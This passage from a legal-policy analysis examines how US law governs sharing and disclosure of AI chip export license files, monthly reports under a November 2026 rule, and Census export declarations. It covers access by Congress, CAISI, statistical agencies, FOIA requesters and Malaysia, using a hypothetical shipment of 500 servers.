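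Officials in these departments may therefore already have the names, chip models and quantities needed to monitor compute. They receive this information to advise on licenses, though, and neither the order nor paragraph (3) clearly lets them build a separate database for another unit. The Treasury Department is not on the list of reviewers, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the November rule for AI chips to Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury analysts who wanted the resulting license files would probably need permission under the case-by-case clause.

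### What "case-by-case" allows

Under subparagraph (3)(D), licensing or enforcement information "may be shared" case by case with agencies that have no enforcement authority under the Act. The 1979 Act had no such clause. In December 1981 Congress added a duty to share information with enforcement agencies, and it extended that duty in 1985, but general law still governed sharing with other agencies.

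If a new compute-monitoring unit asked BIS for an automatic copy of every AI chip license, BIS could object that "case-by-case" ordinarily means deciding each instance on its own facts, and that an automatic feed would decide thousands of instances before anyone had looked at them. The neighboring provisions support this objection. Congress required exchange and regular consultation for enforcement agencies, so it knew how to provide for a continuing flow of information. Also, if (3)(D) allowed an unlimited feed, the words "case-by-case" would add nothing to "may be shared".

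The unit could reply that the Act does not define "case". It does not require a separate decision for each record, or even a request. A case might be one agency's need for a defined set of files, which BIS could examine once and approve for a year. On this view, Congress did not want every agency to have automatic access to everything, and BIS respects that limit if it considers who will receive the data, why they need it and how they will protect it.

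BIS's own use of "case-by-case" in licensing helps the unit somewhat. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to "case-by-case review" but also set standing conditions, including independent testing and a certification that US supply was sufficient. Individual review is evidently compatible with general criteria set in advance. But BIS still decides each application, and an automatic feed would eliminate those individual decisions.

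Energy and State continually receive license applications for review under a standing presidential order, although neither is primarily an enforcer of these controls. This practice probably doesn't depend on (3)(D) allowing more than occasional requests, because ECRA separately recognizes the referral of license applications to other agencies. Commerce also refers the applications individually, so the practice fits even a strict reading of (3)(D).

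A related dispute is whether (3)(D) narrows the sharing that the old law allowed. The 1981 opinion had allowed Commerce to share standard license applications routinely under section 3510, and it was already in place when Congress wrote the case-by-case clause. A lawyer who thinks the clause narrows the old rule would argue that a specific statute from 2018 controls a general one from 1980, and that Congress had no reason to write a limited permission if agencies could still rely on an unlimited one.

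A good answer to the last point is that subparagraph (3)(D) could fill a gap left by the 1981 opinion, while section 3510 continued to cover standard applications. That opinion left doubt about sharing confidential information outside the Paperwork Reduction Act, such as files from the investigation of a single company. Subparagraph (3)(D) covers enforcement information, so it gives BIS clear authority to share those files. It also contains no express prohibition, and the Justice Department's 1985 and 1999 opinions both count against inferring a ban from a permission.

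No published court decision or Justice Department opinion appears to have settled either dispute. Courts may have few chances to do so, because a company often won't know that BIS has shared its file, and if it does find out, the exemption from judicial review would be an obstacle to suing.

The single-request reading seems too strict. Nothing in the text prevents BIS from treating a defined batch as one case, such as all licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia in a given quarter. A permanent copy of the whole licensing database is much harder to justify under (3)(D), so BIS would have to rely on section 3510, which the newer statute may have displaced. Under either provision, the records would remain closed to the public, because paragraph (1) protects the information itself and not just BIS's copy.

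### Reports under the November 2026 rule

The November rule adds to the files covered by section 1761(h) by requiring licenses for more transactions and making some exemptions conditional on reporting.

The new licenses may give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its first regular record of who rents large amounts of computing power abroad. The threshold for Chinese and other restricted customers is 12 million total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. BIS gave data centers that already exceeded it until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together data centers networked to operate as a unit, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among buildings.

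The rule also requires exporters, data centers and foreign chip foundries to check who owns or controls their customers. The companies keep the results unless BIS asks for them. ECRA lets BIS inspect and obtain such records, and paragraph (1) then keeps them from the public.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the AI chips that American-headquartered companies can receive without a license in the five diversion-risk countries must report it. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, places this duty in section 743.10 of the export regulations and describes it as monthly, starting on December 1, 2026. Monthly reports would be much more current than most survey data, and they would cover the foreign data centers of the big American cloud companies.

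EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) describes a second reporting duty. A data center can provide computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company without a license if the company uses it exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online. This exemption, too, applies only if the parties meet reporting requirements. The reports could help a monitor, since the same chips can also train other models and BIS would want to check the stated use.

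Export control already included special reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Special Reporting and Notification* required reports twice a year on certain exports controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. The law firm ArentFox Schiff also describes quarterly reports connected with certain chip designers.

All of these reports fall under paragraph (1), which expressly covers reporting requirements. Clause (3)(D) less clearly applies, because it mentions only "licensing or enforcement information", and a sale to an American cloud company is reported because it needed no license. If the reports are not licensing information, the case-by-case limit does not apply, and BIS could rely on section 3510 to pass them to another agency every month. BIS might argue that reporting is a condition of avoiding the license requirement and is therefore part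 of licensing. The question deserves an early answer from Commerce's lawyers, because the reports may be easier to share regularly than the license files.

The rule's terms may still change. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and the Secretary can add countries to the list of five, which would bring more sales into the files.

### The file on the 500 servers

BIS investigators can use everything in the license file for the 500 servers, and ECRA authorizes them to inspect the Malaysian data center after shipment. CBP can get the same file from BIS to check the shipment before it leaves Los Angeles. Neither agency needs a case-by-case decision to do any of this.

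CAISI has no enforcement authority. If it asked BIS for this one file to estimate what the Malaysian operator could train, (3)(D) would clearly allow BIS to share it, and BIS could remove the price first. The phrase less clearly covers a request for every Malaysian license each quarter. Because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which does have enforcement authority, it could also make an argument that outside agencies cannot, that (3)(D) does not restrict sharing within the department at all. However, the clause refers to "offices" as well as departments and agencies, and CAISI is an office without enforcement powers, so a documented decision would be safer.

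The same clause would apply to a statistical agency, which would need more records. If it wanted to add the 4,000 chips to a quarterly series on exports of AI equipment, it would need the records of every license, every quarter. The exclusion for census data would not stop BIS from giving the Census Bureau these records, because it protects information the bureau already holds under section 9. It is less clear whether BIS can approve the series as a single case. A written decision covering a year of specified records would be reasonable, but the agency could not count on BIS to renew it.

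Paragraph (2) removes the problem for congressional committees by giving a committee a right to license records if its chair or senior minority member asks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used such records in November 2026 when it released figures on chip approvals for China, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

A FOIA request from an outside group would almost certainly fail. Lessner could not get even a list of license holders, and this file identifies the seller, the buyer and the goods. Under Exemption 3, BIS can withhold even the number of chips if that number comes from a single license. The group's best hope is that BIS publishes national totals or that the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

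The Malaysian government is in a similar position when it asks the US government for the names of chip importers. According to EconoTimes, Malaysia's trade ministry has been checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix were later re-exported lawfully, and US license files might help. But paragraph (3) provides for sharing only with federal agencies. The Secretary could determine that disclosure is in the national interest and, following the reasoning of the 1981 opinion, limit it to Malaysian officials. That is probably the safest way to give Malaysia the buyer's name, unless another law or an agreement between the two governments authorizes the transfer.

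## How Congress obtains license records and can publish them

Congress can read and publish license files without the Commerce Secretary's consent. Section 1761(h)(2) of ECRA lets one senior member of a committee demand the records and lets the full committee decide whether to make them public. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS records that named Chinese buyers and showed approvals for nearly 880,000 AI chips. The release gives outsiders a rare chance to compare license files with what companies delivered.

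### Who can demand the records and who can release them

The right of access covers "any information obtained at any time" under ECRA, the export regulations or the 1979 Act, including license applications and required reports. BIS must provide the information if the chair or ranking minority member (the leading member from the smaller party) of a committee with "appropriate jurisdiction" asks for it. The ranking member's right matters because the minority party ordinarily can't issue a subpoena. Either member could request the monthly reports that the November rule requires.

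ECRA does not define "appropriate jurisdiction". The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee clearly have it, since the President must notify both before changing the export regulations. A committee that oversees AI research but not exports would have a weaker claim to it.

Under the U.S. Code, neither a congressional committee nor any of its members may disclose information "submitted on a confidential basis" unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The provision sets no criteria for that determination and does not require a recorded vote or notice to the companies, but a decision by the chair alone would not satisfy it. An older export law had almost the same rule.

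The phrase "submitted on a confidential basis" is less clear. If it refers to what exporters filed with BIS, it protects a buyer's name and the price, but perhaps not a national total that BIS calculated. If it refers to what BIS sent to the committee, BIS could also restrict the total by marking it confidential. The older law's wording slightly favors the first reading, but a committee that wants to publish totals would be safer making the finding.

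The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can obtain license records itself, subject to the limits in the general law on its access to agency records. Its staff may disclose companies' confidential submissions only to Congress. GAO could therefore compare BIS's approvals with later shipments and give a committee the details, while leaving the confidential data out of its public report.

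### What BIS has handed over

Paragraph (2) sets no deadline, and committees have waited a long time for records. In January 2023, Michael McCaul, then the new chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about six requests that BIS had answered late, partly or not at all. The letter, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), includes his November 2020 request for quarterly details of individual license applications. BIS sent a single batch six months later, covering only the Chinese technology company Huawei and the chip maker SMIC.

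In March 2022, McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio asked for every SMIC license decision, with monthly updates. Almost nine months later, they received a two-page letter with no license data. The statute doesn't settle whether one request can cover records BIS hasn't yet received, so a committee that wants ongoing updates would be safer renewing its request each month. As chairman, McCaul could threaten BIS with "compulsory process", meaning a subpoena. A ranking member has the same right to the records but usually needs the majority's help to enforce it.

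On December 22, 2025, two ranking members, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, demanded the records behind the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and set a deadline of January 12, 2026. Meeks's office interprets ECRA as covering applications, approvals, license conditions and supporting evidence (*House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025).

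By July, Congress had at least some of this information. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House committee that Commerce had provided a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. He did not say which request Commerce was answering.

Warren used the statute again on July 23, 2026, to ask about chip foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. A January 2025 rule required foundries to presume that such chips needed an export license unless the foundries completed certain checks. But Warren argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn Over Information* (2026) that this rule depended on the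 unenforced license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. She demanded documents and information about the resulting loophole.

Neither Warren nor Commerce appears to have made any reply public. The November rule requires foundries to check their customers, which may address part of her concern but does not replace the documents she demanded. Her demand also exposed a limit of the statute, because BIS has no application to give a committee if a foundry ships chips without applying for a license. The right applies to information BIS has "obtained", a word that fits a company's filing better than an internal memo about whether to enforce a rule.

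Warren sent Commerce a second letter on July 29 and requested answers by August 12. In the letter, which is on the Senate Banking Committee's website, she asked why the average license took 62 days to process, up from 38 in 2023, and whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself. She also asked for BIS's 2024 annual report, which ECRA requires. Most of these questions sought explanations rather than records, so paragraph (2) would not clearly compel BIS to answer them.

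### The annual report required since 2025

Congress tried to reduce its dependence on requests by passing the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which President Trump signed as Public Law 119-34 on August 19, 2025. The law requires Commerce to report every year to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. For each application it covers, the report must include the names of the applicant and end user, the end user's location, a brief description of the goods, their estimated value, BIS's decision and the date of the application. It must also list the date, place and result of each end-use check, in which officials verify how a buyer is using the goods, and include aggregate statistics on the applications.

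The report covers only buyers that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and are on BIS's Entity List or Military End-User List. The Entity List names foreign companies and organizations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. The report would not cover a listed company's unlisted subsidiary in Malaysia. Commerce must also leave out anything that could jeopardize an investigation.

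Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that Congress could already request all the information the law gives it. In practice, the law helps because the committees don't have to know what to ask for. Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer, expects exporters to become more cautious. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer: Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law*, he warned that a company could sue over a leak, but only after its reputation had suffered.

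The law exempts everything in the annual report from BIS except the aggregate statistics from public disclosure. The exemption falls under paragraph (1) of section 1761(h), which lets the Secretary release records in the national interest. Akin Gump instead cites paragraph (2) and its full-committee finding. The difference could matter because paragraph (2) covers information that a chair or ranking member requested, and BIS sends the annual report without a request. A committee could avoid the problem by requesting the same records before publishing them.

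An outside research group may be able to get the aggregate statistics from BIS under FOIA. Congress left them out of the confidentiality clause, so the group could argue that Congress did not intend them to be secret. It would have no comparable argument for the individual entries.

The first report was due by August 19, 2026. Neither BIS nor the two committees appear to have said publicly whether it arrived. The reporting duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Commerce could cite a lack of funds to excuse a delay. Warren's request for the 2024 annual report also suggests that BIS does not always submit such reports on time.

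### The records released in November 2026

House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast announced the release of the records on November 19. The main document was a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). It covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, across 21 applications.

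| Approved buyer | Chips | Share of approvals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

Nvidia accounted for almost 580,000 of the approved chips, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). That leaves about 300,000 for AMD. The totals alone do not show whether BIS denied licenses for the other 2.56 million chips or was still considering some of them.

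The committee highlighted four buyers because they are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The four together received about 31% of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that companies on the list had received more than 30% of the chips "sent to China". But the records show only that BIS approved the sales, and list the licenses as "Approved, not shipped".

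The committee also linked Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres, which appeared on several Nvidia applications, to a risk of smuggling. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies". Neither company responded to CNBC's requests for comment. The committee added that every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as low.

Commerce defended the approvals by citing the extra security requirements in its January 2026 rule. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several agencies take part in the decisions and that Congress had also received information about denials. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). AMD said it complies with US export law and has rigorous procedures for doing so.

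### Whether the committee voted

Inquisitr reported that committee members voted on November 19 to make the documents public under ECRA, but gave no tally. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), credits Mast alone, and neither it nor the Reuters account carried by AsiaOne mentions a vote. The committee may well have made the required finding, but one brief report is weak evidence that it did.

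Earlier releases are better documented. In October 2021, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to grant McCaul's request to publish data on licenses for Huawei and SMIC (Malay Mail, 2021). McCaul was then the ranking member, so he needed support from the Democratic majority. The records showed 113 approved licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. When the committee released more license data in 2023, it announced a committee decision, and McCaul thanked Meeks for supporting it.

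ECRA lets a committee chair acting alone demand records that companies submitted in confidence, but not publish them. If Mast released any such information in 2026 without the committee, he exceeded his authority. Nvidia and AMD did not challenge the release in the replies that news outlets quoted, and a lawsuit could not make the figures secret again.

### Approvals compared with deliveries

A monitor who saw the BIS summary in May and added 879,868 chips to China's total would have greatly overstated it. Reuters reported that month that the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 but that none had received any. In July, Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but amounted to "very few". Later, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If there were five such companies, they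 would have received about 50,000 chips in total, or about 9% of the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved.

Nvidia's reported revenue suggests a larger number. In November the company reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of the H200 and related chips in China, according to Inquisitr. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 per chip, that revenue would equal 80,000 to 120,000 chips, or roughly 14% to 21% of Nvidia's approved total. The estimate is rough because the revenue includes other products and covers only one quarter, but both estimates suggest that most of the approved chips had not been delivered.

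US license files also don't show whether the buyer's government has allowed the purchase. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. An American license can remain valid while Chinese officials block the purchase, and the BIS summary would still list the license as approved.

License files are more useful for studying demand and US policy. On December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, nearly three times the number of chips that BIS approved for Tencent from Nvidia and AMD combined. But the 3.4 million chips in the applications may overstate what Chinese companies wanted. An exporter that expects BIS to cut its request has a reason to ask for more, and Nvidia and AMD may both have applied to supply the same project.

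The files are also useful for finding suspicious intermediaries. An investigator with all the applications could notice the same little-known company in several of them and check whether it had a real office. Someone with only national totals could not do this. The exporters' own ratings of diversion risk would have been little help, because every application received the same rating.

Publication delays make the records less useful to outsiders. The BIS summary came out six months after its date. In 2021 the committee published data about five months after receiving it in May. Outsiders can still use the records to judge BIS's decisions, but the records come out too late to help stop a shipment or keep an estimate of China's AI compute current.

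### Whether the annual report would have covered these buyers

The annual report would probably have omitted Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, the four companies that the committee highlighted, because they do not appear to have been on BIS's Entity List or Military End-User List during those months. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is separate from both. The report would have included the other approved buyers only if they were on one of the BIS lists.

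The administration can also affect what the report covers by choosing whom to list. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Commerce had held off adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. As long as DeepSeek is on neither list, the annual report will omit any license for a sale to it, regardless of how many chips the license covers.

Even for listed buyers, the law requires only an estimated value, not the number of chips. Legis1 reported from the July hearing that BIS had approved roughly $10 billion in H200 licenses. At the same assumed prices, that value would suggest 333,000 to 500,000 chips, but the released records show almost 580,000 approved by May. A bill described in The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026) would let members of both committees see chip numbers and end users. Until Congress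 passes a similar measure, a chair or ranking member will have to ask for the count.

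## Export declarations held by the Census Bureau

BIS's list of approved chip sales to China did not show how many chips had been shipped. Export declarations help establish that number for goods leaving a US port, and the Census Bureau controls access to them. The public can almost never see the declarations, but another federal agency can get a continuing supply for up to three years. This arrangement is firmer than the "case-by-case" sharing that ECRA allows for license files.

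### Why a statistical agency holds shipment records

The Census Bureau collects export declarations under a statistics law, chapter 9 of title 13, which Congress enacted in 1962. The law directs the Commerce Secretary to compile and publish figures on imports and exports, and the Secretary has delegated that work to the Bureau. Export-control agencies need many of the same facts. The Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations (FTR)* (2025), a rule that took effect in September 2025, explains that Commerce developed the Automated Export System, through which exporters file, to also serve the enforcement work of CBP, BIS and the State Department. Congress ordered electronic filing for controlled goods in 1999 and for all declarations in 2002.

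Exporters file a single declaration, so they avoid the duplication that steel importers face. But the Census Bureau decides what the declaration contains, and it needs different information than an investigator does. When a commenter on the 2025 rule suggested a separate field for the end user, the bureau declined because the existing consignee field met its statistical needs.

The bureau also removed wording that tied the consignees on the declaration to those on the license. The license's end user may appear on the declaration as the ultimate consignee, and the license's ultimate consignee may appear as the intermediate consignee. An investigator matching the two records should therefore compare all the names, regardless of role.

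The description of the goods is limited to 45 characters, enough for a server's model name but not its specifications. Codes can be more useful. Export Compliance Daily's *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC* (2024) describes two codes that the bureau introduced for chips just below BIS's control thresholds, which some exporters could ship without a license if they notified BIS. The bureau plans a rule requiring exporters to report the country of origin, which would help analysts distinguish servers made in Taiwan from those made elsewhere.

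### Section 301(g) and the missing section 9

Section 301(g) of title 13, added in June 1980, makes export declarations "exempt from public disclosure" unless the Secretary determines that the exemption would be contrary to the national interest. It protects declarations "wherever located", so a requester can't avoid it by asking BIS or CBP for a copy. The wording closely resembles the license clause that the Ninth Circuit accepted under Exemption 3 in Lessner's case, and a FOIA request for declarations would probably fail for the same reasons.

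The statute is less restrictive about sharing within the government. In 1981 the Department of Justice concluded that a ban on "public disclosure" of license information did not stop Commerce from giving it to other agencies, and the same reasoning fits section 301(g). Section 30.60 of the Foreign Trade Regulations limits agencies more tightly.

That regulation, section 30.60, has a strong legal basis. Section 302, in the U.S. Code's *Collection and publication*, lets the Secretary make rules for the "confidentiality, publication, or disclosure" of trade information. The Labor Department had no comparable authority for its disclosure rule in *Chrysler*. An agency that Commerce has refused would therefore struggle to use section 3510 to get around the regulation. But Commerce could relax it without new legislation if the other departments involved agreed. Homeland Security and State both approved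 the 2025 changes.

The Census Bureau also runs business surveys, and section 9 of title 13 reserves the answers for statistical use. That restriction does not cover the bureau's trade records. Section 307 lists the general census provisions that apply to chapter 9, which governs trade statistics. The list begins "The following sections only" and goes from section 7 to section 11, omitting section 9.

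Section 214, one of the provisions on the list, punishes census staff who disclose information that section 9 protects. This penalty does not extend section 9 to new records, and Congress gave export declarations their own rule in section 301(g). The other side can argue that Congress was unlikely to apply the penalty to trade records without also applying section 9. But applying section 9 would prevent enforcement agencies from using the declarations. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress also authorized money in 2002 to give the State Department "full access" to the filing system, which would make little sense if section 9 applied.

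The exception for section 9 data in ECRA's sharing duty therefore does not cover export declarations. If a Commerce official who administers export controls finds signs of chip smuggling in a declaration, section 9 does not excuse the official from telling the responsible enforcement agency.

ECRA's case-by-case clause fits export declarations less well, because it covers information obtained under ECRA, and the Census Bureau collects declarations under title 13. BIS could argue that both laws apply, since its export regulations also require some of the entries, including the control number. An agency without enforcement powers would be safer asking the Census Bureau.

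### Official purposes and compute monitoring

In the eCFR text, Section 30.60 allows declarations to be used only for official purposes that the Secretary has authorized. It names the State Department, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and CBP as users for export control, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics as users for statistics. The words "such as" allow for other agencies that do similar work. Any others need authorization from the Secretary or the Census Bureau's director, and must have their own legal authority for the use.

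The regulation then lists eight official purposes. Several, such as proving an export to support a refund of customs duties, have little to do with AI compute. The rest fit some kinds of monitoring much better than others.

| Use of the declarations | Closest official purpose | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Match shipments to AI chip licenses | Enforcing export laws | Clear |
| Trace chips smuggled through third countries | Detecting and investigating violations | Clear |
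| Estimate what a lawful foreign buyer could train | Assessing security threats | Disputed |
| Publish quarterly totals of AI server exports | Preparing statistics | Clear |
| Count the world's AI chips by country | Preparing statistics | Good, if the results are only totals |
| Count the world's AI chips by named owner | Assessing security threats | Weak without a link to a threat |

The security purpose covers threats "such as money laundering, and other potential violations" of US and foreign criminal laws. The word "other" suggests that the analysis must concern possible crimes. Smuggling chips to China would qualify, but a Malaysian operator that buys servers lawfully commits no crime, even if it later trains a dangerous model. CAISI could reasonably reply that money laundering is only an example and that the list of purposes is expressly open-ended, but it would have to persuade the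 Census Bureau.

A general count of the world's AI chips is harder to classify because it does not enforce a law and may not address a particular threat. Its best justification is the preparation of statistics. An agency could total exports by chip type, destination and quarter for that purpose, even if national security officials later read the totals. But if the agency published or shared the number of chips each company owned, it would no longer be describing groups and would need another justification.

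The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Statistics Security Guidelines for Federal Government Agencies* (2007) require an agency that wants records of individual shipments to show that totals compiled to its own specifications would not be enough. Export declarations can supply only part of a world count, and if that part is counted by country and quarter, such totals might well be enough. The agency would then not need to see any declarations.

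### How the 2014 rule widened access

The 2006 SAFE Port Act established a single portal for the trade data that federal agencies require. In February 2014, an executive order called on agencies to streamline the export and import process. That August, the Census Bureau rewrote section 30.60 so that agencies "with appropriate authority" could view export data directly in the filing system. The bureau predicted that other agencies would use declarations more as a result (Federal Register, 2014).

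The portal also combined data that agencies collect under different laws, and each agency's disclosure rules still apply to its own data. An analyst may therefore see two entries about the same shipment and be free to share only one of them. Before requesting a data field, anyone monitoring compute should find out which agency's law requires exporters to supply it.

The Census Bureau put the rule into effect on the day it published it, without first taking comments, an omission that had helped defeat the Labor Department's rule in *Chrysler*. The bureau invoked the "good cause" exception, arguing that delay could hold up exports and hamper enforcement. It accepted comments until October 21, 2014, and adopted the rule unchanged the following February in its *Foreign Trade Regulations (FTR)* (2015). A chip company that objected to another agency's access could still challenge the procedure,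 but its case would be weaker than Chrysler's.

### Past national interest determinations and their conditions

Agencies outside the regular group of users have obtained declarations through national interest determinations. The Department of Commerce's *System of Records Notices* (2009) lists recipients for statistical work, including the Army Corps of Engineers, the Foreign Agricultural Service and the Federal Reserve Board. It also lists recipients for export enforcement and related purposes, including BIS, the Justice Department, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the Office of Naval Intelligence.

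Naval Intelligence is a useful precedent for a compute monitor because it does not license or prosecute exporters. The notice also allows determinations in "other circumstances" that serve the national interest, so a suspected violation is not always necessary. However, the notice does not specify which goods or dates the earlier determinations covered. A determination about suspicious cargo ships would be of little help to a unit that wanted records of every AI server export.

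Under the 2007 guidelines, an agency applies by writing to the Census Bureau's director, specifying the fields it wants, citing the legislation that supports its request and explaining how it will use the data. The director can approve a single file or a continuing supply, for up to three years. The two agencies then sign an agreement that limits access to authorized staff, who must renew a nondisclosure agreement every year. The bureau inspects the recipient's premises before sending the data and at least once every three years afterward. When the work ends, the recipient must destroy or return the data.

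The agreement also bars the recipient from publishing anything compiled from the confidential records, or sharing those records with another agency, without the bureau's written consent. If BIS held its copies on these terms, CAISI could not avoid the application process by asking BIS for them. The recipient also needs new approval to use the records for a new purpose. An analyst who received declarations for a statistical study and noticed a suspicious buyer might have to ask before using the data for an investigation, so a monitoring unit should have its agreement cover referrals to BIS from the start.

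Section 301(g) does not require a separate decision for each record. Commerce approves a defined supply of records for several years at a time, which gives some support to reading ECRA's "case-by-case" clause the same way, although the two statutes are worded differently.

Under the 2009 notice, the Census Bureau kept individual export records indefinitely, but other agencies could view them for only five years. If those periods still apply, an agency searching in December 2026 could see records back to December 2021, which would cover all exports since the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. The agency would need the bureau's help to study exports from before December 2021.

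A federal employee or contractor who leaks a declaration faces statutory civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and may be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act. The Census Bureau's *Data Confidentiality Notice* (2009) gives the maximum criminal fine as $250,000, above the general federal limit of $100,000.

### Exporters, outsiders and foreign governments

An exporter can download its own filing history from the government portal (Torres and Brewster, 2026, *Automated Export System (AES) Direct Shipment Manager vs Automated Commercial Environment (ACE)*). But Section 30.60 forbids exporters and their agents from giving the official record to state or local agencies, nongovernmental groups, private individuals, foreign persons or foreign governments "for any purpose". A chip seller therefore could not contribute its declarations to an academic study.

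The 2025 rule tightened these restrictions. It barred exporters from supplying declarations for export marketing or for any purpose related to tax collection, except refunds and similar claims. It also replaced "foreign entities" with the broader term "foreign persons". Even the foreign buyer can't receive the official declaration for its own purchase.

Foreign governments' requests for export declarations had already been growing. In October 2022 the Census Bureau responded with a notice, *Disclosure of Electronic Export Information (EEI) to Foreign Entities and Foreign Governments* (2022), telling exporters to refuse. Exporters could instead provide the transaction number that the system assigns to a filing, or a commercial document such as an invoice. The transaction number contains none of the shipment's details, but an invoice usually shows the buyer, the goods and the price. The rule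 therefore keeps the declaration secret but does not stop the exporter from revealing the facts in it.

Federal officials also may not disclose declarations without authorization, but the Secretary can permit disclosure through a national interest determination. Section 301(g) does not limit who may receive information after such a determination, so in principle the Secretary could release declarations to an ally or to the public. The regulation requires the Secretary to weigh both confidentiality and national security, and allows safeguards on further distribution. According to the Commerce notice, every release under a determination as of 2009 had gone to a US government agency, so a release to a foreign government would have broken with past practice.

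Canada receives detailed US trade records, but they cover imports, not exports. A Census Bureau privacy assessment counts 86 fields for each US import from Canada, and the agreement between the two countries limits the data to statistical use. This arrangement depends on US Customs and Border Protection's authority over import data, so it would not justify sending export declarations to Malaysia.

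### The declarations for the 500 servers

Suppose the seller flies 300 of the servers to Malaysia in December and the other 200 in January. It files two declarations that cite the same BIS license. Together they use up the license's allowance, so a third declaration citing it would give BIS's investigators a reason to act. CBP can compare each declaration with the license before the plane leaves. Both agencies are clearly using the declarations to enforce export law.

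CAISI would probably need a national interest determination to see the two declarations. The license file would be more useful for estimating what the operator could train. The declarations would mainly add the departure dates and the number of servers on each flight. CAISI could also ask the Census Bureau for a monthly total of licensed AI servers sent to Malaysia, but if these servers were the only ones counted, the total would reveal the sale. Under the 2007 guidelines, such a total is confidential.

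Export declarations are easier for a statistical agency to use than the license files. The Census Bureau already holds the declarations for statistics, and the regulation names the Bureau of Economic Analysis as a user. Either agency could include the 500 servers in a quarterly export series without asking BIS to treat the series as a single "case". It could use the export control number to separate AI servers from other machines under the same tariff number, but it would still have to keep the published figures from revealing the seller's business.

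A congressional committee's right to see export declarations is less certain than its right to information under ECRA. The 1980 law that created section 301(g) does not authorize anyone to withhold information from Congress, but it does not give a chair or ranking member a right to demand that information. The committee could subpoena the declarations. A ranking member without the votes for a subpoena might argue that the declarations are reports required by the export regulations and therefore fall under ECRA's right of access. That argument is plausible for licensed AI servers, but if it succeeded, ECRA's limits on disclosure by committees would also apply.

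An outside research group could ask the seller for the invoice, but the seller has no duty to provide it. Without the invoice, the group would have to rely on published trade statistics.

Malaysian officials can also use Malaysian law to seek the buyer's invoices, because the buyer is within their jurisdiction, and compare them with the import declaration without American help. This should work if the buyer keeps honest records. If it has forged its invoices or disappeared, the American declarations would be valuable independent evidence, but Malaysia would need the Commerce Secretary's permission to see them.

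## Import entries and cargo manifests

Export declarations cover only goods that leave the United States. For AI servers entering the country, the government has import entries and cargo manifests. CBP keeps the importer's entry confidential, including the tariff number and value. The law makes part of the carrier's manifest public when the goods come by sea, but many AI servers come by air or truck.

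### Why import entries stay closed

Under its regulations, CBP won't produce confidential business data for a lawsuit without the owner's consent, and the regulations give entry information as an example of such data. CBP treats FOIA requests the same way. Its predecessor, the U.S. Customs Service, told one requester that it had a "firm policy" of withholding entry information from third parties under Exemption 4.

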